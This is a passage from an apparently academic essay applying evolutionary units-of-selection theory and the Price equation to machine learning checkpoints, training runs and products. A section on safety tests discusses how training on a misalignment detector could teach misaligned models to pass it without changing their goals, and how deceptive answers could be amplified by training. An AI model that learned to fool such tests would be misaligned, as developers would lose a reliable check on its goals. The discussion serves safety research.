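These positions imply different descriptions of the three machine learning cases. Keeping the best of 16 checkpoints would be selection for Bouchard, weak selection for Bourrat, minimal selection for Papale and culling for Godfrey-Smith. A model that stays in service is similar, except that its share of use can grow. *Chemostat model for evolution by persistence* discusses a comparable case, a bacterial clone in a laboratory vessel. The clone only persists, but its cells reproduce. A deployed model also persists while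 conversations begin and end, but one conversation does not normally produce the next.

A recurring output type is most like the researcher's bacteria, with the model's weights in place of the spreadsheet. This case could count as full natural selection under Charbonneau's and Papale's conditions, but not under Zhang and Li's biological standard, because the replies have no parents.

The value of w is the same under all these descriptions. The disagreement matters more for what repeated selection can achieve, which depends on whether new variation appears between rounds. Deleting checkpoints adds no variation, but a reinforcement-learning update can make unsampled replies more likely, so later updates can reinforce new replies. In this respect, training on outputs is closer to ordinary evolution than keeping a checkpoint is, even though a checkpoint is a better-defined object.

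### Measuring heredity

Okasha and Otsuka relate descendants' traits to their parents' with a slope, here called h, that can serve as a test of heredity for any proposed unit. If h is 1, differences between parents persist in full. If h is 0, parents' traits do not predict their descendants' traits. If h is above 1, the differences grow. The earlier invented examples give the following slopes.

| Unit | Trait before | Trait after | Slope |
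|---|---|---|---|
| Four unchanged checkpoints | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | The same | 1 |
| Runs A to D in the two-by-two experiment | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Members A to D in population-based training | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Agreeing replies and corrections, by politeness | 1, 1/3 | 1, 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Products X and Y | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0 |

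A product line that is the only member of its population has no slope, because there is no variation to measure. Identical replies always have a slope of 1 because the analyst's mapping matches them by their text, so that slope is not evidence of heredity.

The slope indicates how long the effect of selection will last. Suppose one round of selection raises the parents' mean by S, and every later round of training has the same slope h, with no further selection. After t rounds, the expected remaining difference is hᵗS. If S is 0.10, then after three rounds 0.073 remains when h is 0.9, but only 0.0125 when h is 0.5. A developer who finds a low slope should select after training, or select again after each round. Products X and Y both ended with an agreement rate of 0.40, so the slope was zero and the users' move to X made no difference to the final rate.

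Descendants have to include surviving parents as well as new offspring. Bourrat (2015), in *How to Read ‘Heritability’ in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection*, discusses a model in which type A survives each time step with probability 0.7 and type B with probability 0.3. Every survivor has one offspring, which is equally likely to be of either type. The slope of offspring type on parent type is therefore zero, yet A becomes more common because the surviving parents keep their type. Counting each survivor as its own descendant raises the slope to 0.5. The same applies when a developer keeps old checkpoints alongside their retrained copies.

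Discarded units are harder to include. Bourrat assigns a unit without descendants the average trait value of the later population, because a unit whose descendants match the average has the same effect on the mean as a unit with no descendants. This convention works for the population total but can distort the slope. For runs A to D, the result depends heavily on how the analyst treats A and B.

| Treatment of A and B | Slope |
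|---|---|
| Assign both the later mean, 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Train both and measure them | 0.5 |
| Assume no change | 1.7 |
| Leave both out | 2 |

Only training A and B measures what they would have passed on.

Even a correct slope can give a poor forecast. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, three individuals have a height of 1 and three have a height of 2. Five have one offspring each, with the same height as the parent. The sixth, who is tall, has seven offspring with an average height of 1.57. The slope is 0.86 and tall individuals have more offspring, but the mean stays at 1.5 because the most fertile tall individual passes on its height poorly. In the two-by-two experiment, the slope predicts twice the actual gain from choosing C and D. The slope also leaves out any shift that affects all descendants equally, so an analyst should report the line's intercept too.

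Bourrat notes that parents and offspring may also be alike because they live in similar environments, rather than because of descent. For example, a developer might replace a chatbot's model but keep its system prompt, and the prompt might make both versions agreeable. Testing the two models without the prompt would show how much of the resemblance is due to the models themselves.

Measurement error usually lowers the slope. If an analyst estimates the original rate for each of runs A to D from 100 answers, sampling error adds about 0.0018 to the rates' variance of 0.0125. A true slope of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.44.

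### The unit that someone can act on

In practice, the choice of unit depends on the decision to be made. A developer can choose among runs or change what reinforcement learning rewards, a customer can choose among products, and a company that builds on another firm's model can edit its prompts, so each has reason to measure a different unit. Boudry and Friederich point out that people decide which systems to release, which is a reason to count the versions they choose between.

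This approach can miss the cause. If a model became agreeable in training, a customer can avoid it by switching products, even though competition between products did not make it agreeable. Krupp's criterion, which picks the level at which the cause operates, is better for explaining the past. Krupp compares an adaptation to a thermostat, which responds to the temperature at its sensor. Latitude and air pressure can affect that temperature, but heating the sensor alone would turn on the air conditioning even in a cold room. Similarly, a program that rewards individual answers responds to their text, while a developer who ranks finished runs responds to their test results. The causal unit is whatever the program or developer compares.

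### Choosing with a test and training on it

A developer may need to decide whether to use a safety test to choose among finished runs or to train them. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that the two uses have very different results. Suppose 10 per cent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developer intended. Suppose also that 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones pass the test.

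Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who tries ideas at random until a model passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of getting an aligned model. MacDermott expects the chance to be only 10 per cent if the developer trains on the test instead. MacDermott assumes that a small change to a misaligned model's weights can make it pass without making it aligned, so training would teach models to pass without changing their goals. MacDermott presents this outcome as likely, not certain, because nobody can be sure how the extra training signal would affect the path training takes.

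With runs as units, the Price equation separates the two methods.

| Use of the test | Trait | Selection term | Within-unit term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing runs | Passes the test | +0.82 | 0 |
| Choosing runs | Is aligned | +0.40 | 0 |
| Training runs | Passes the test | 0 | +0.82 |
| Training runs | Is aligned | 0 | 0 |

If outputs were the units, an increase in safe answers would count as selection under either method, so the distinction between the methods would disappear. This choice would also hide any difference between an aligned model and a misaligned one that gives the same answers. Runs are therefore the better unit for this question.

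The amount of information in the choice helps to explain the difference. Naming one of n runs takes log₂ n bits, so picking one of 16 supplies at most 4 bits. Fitness gives the same figure. The chosen run has fitness w = n and the others have w = 0, so the average of w log₂ w is (1/n) × n log₂ n = log₂ n. Over many repetitions, always picking the highest score shifts the distribution of runs by less than this. The formula for best-of-n sampling gives a shift of log₂ n − (n − 1)/(n ln 2), or about 2.6 bits for 16 runs.

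Choosing one of n runs can make any kind of run at most n times as likely. If one run in 100,000 has a flaw that lets it deceive the test, choosing from 16 runs raises the chance of choosing such a run to at most 16 in 100,000. Training applies selection pressure at every step, so its effects can compound. If a model gives a deceptive answer once in 100,000 samples and each of 10,000 updates makes that answer 0.1 per cent more likely, its probability rises about 22,000-fold, to 0.22.

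Repeated choices weaken the contrast. Picking one of 16 runs in each of ten rounds, with new variation each time, can supply up to 40 bits. MacDermott acknowledges that developers usually let earlier scores guide what they try next, so they can overfit to the test, but notes that overfitting is much less of a problem when choosing models than when training them.

The argument also depends on how good the ideas and the test are. If only 1 per cent of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, choosing by the test raises the chance of alignment to about 2 per cent. A reader of the post objected that the ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them work and a 90 per cent chance that none do. Some model will eventually pass either way, so the chance of alignment remains 10 per cent. The runs do not differ in alignment,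 so Lewontin's first condition fails and the test cannot select for alignment.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a 2025 post, agrees that training on a test makes it a worse measure of alignment, and warns that training on very similar tests can do the same. It suggests that rejecting models early in training, while they are weaker, is probably better than waiting until the end. Training on a test could still be the better choice if it made enough models aligned. In MacDermott's example, it would have to raise the aligned share above 50 per cent.

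In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had AI agents propose training methods, try them on a model and improve them over many rounds using safety benchmarks. The units of selection were training methods, much like the recipes in a search for learning rates. The best methods significantly reduced all ten of the failures they targeted, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Many rounds of choosing by score can therefore produce methods that also work beyond the benchmark. However, the experiment did not compare using a test to choose methods with using the same test for training, and it does not rule out flaws that none of the tests could detect.

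### What a decomposition must state

Others can check a decomposition only if the analyst states every choice behind it. Gardner's four elements cover the unit, the population, the trait and fitness. In machine learning, the analyst also has to state the parent-offspring mapping, when units are counted, and how the analysis treats entrants and discarded units.

| Item | Statement for the original example of runs A to D |
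|---|---|
| Unit | A training run, identified by its weights |
| Populations | All four starting runs and all four trained copies, weighted equally |
| Trait | Share of answers that agree with a false claim, on a fixed set of prompts |
| Fitness | Share of the later population divided by share of the earlier one: 0, 0, 2 and 2 |
| Mapping | Each copy descends from the run whose weights the developer copied |
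| Counting times | Before the developer discards A and B, and after the further training |
| Entrants | None; if there were any, the mean used for comparison |
| Discarded units | A and B, with no Δz; if the analysis needs one, how the analyst measured or estimated it |

The analyst should also publish each unit's shares and trait values, so that others can repeat the calculation with a different mapping. Choosing the unit before calculating the terms is another safeguard.
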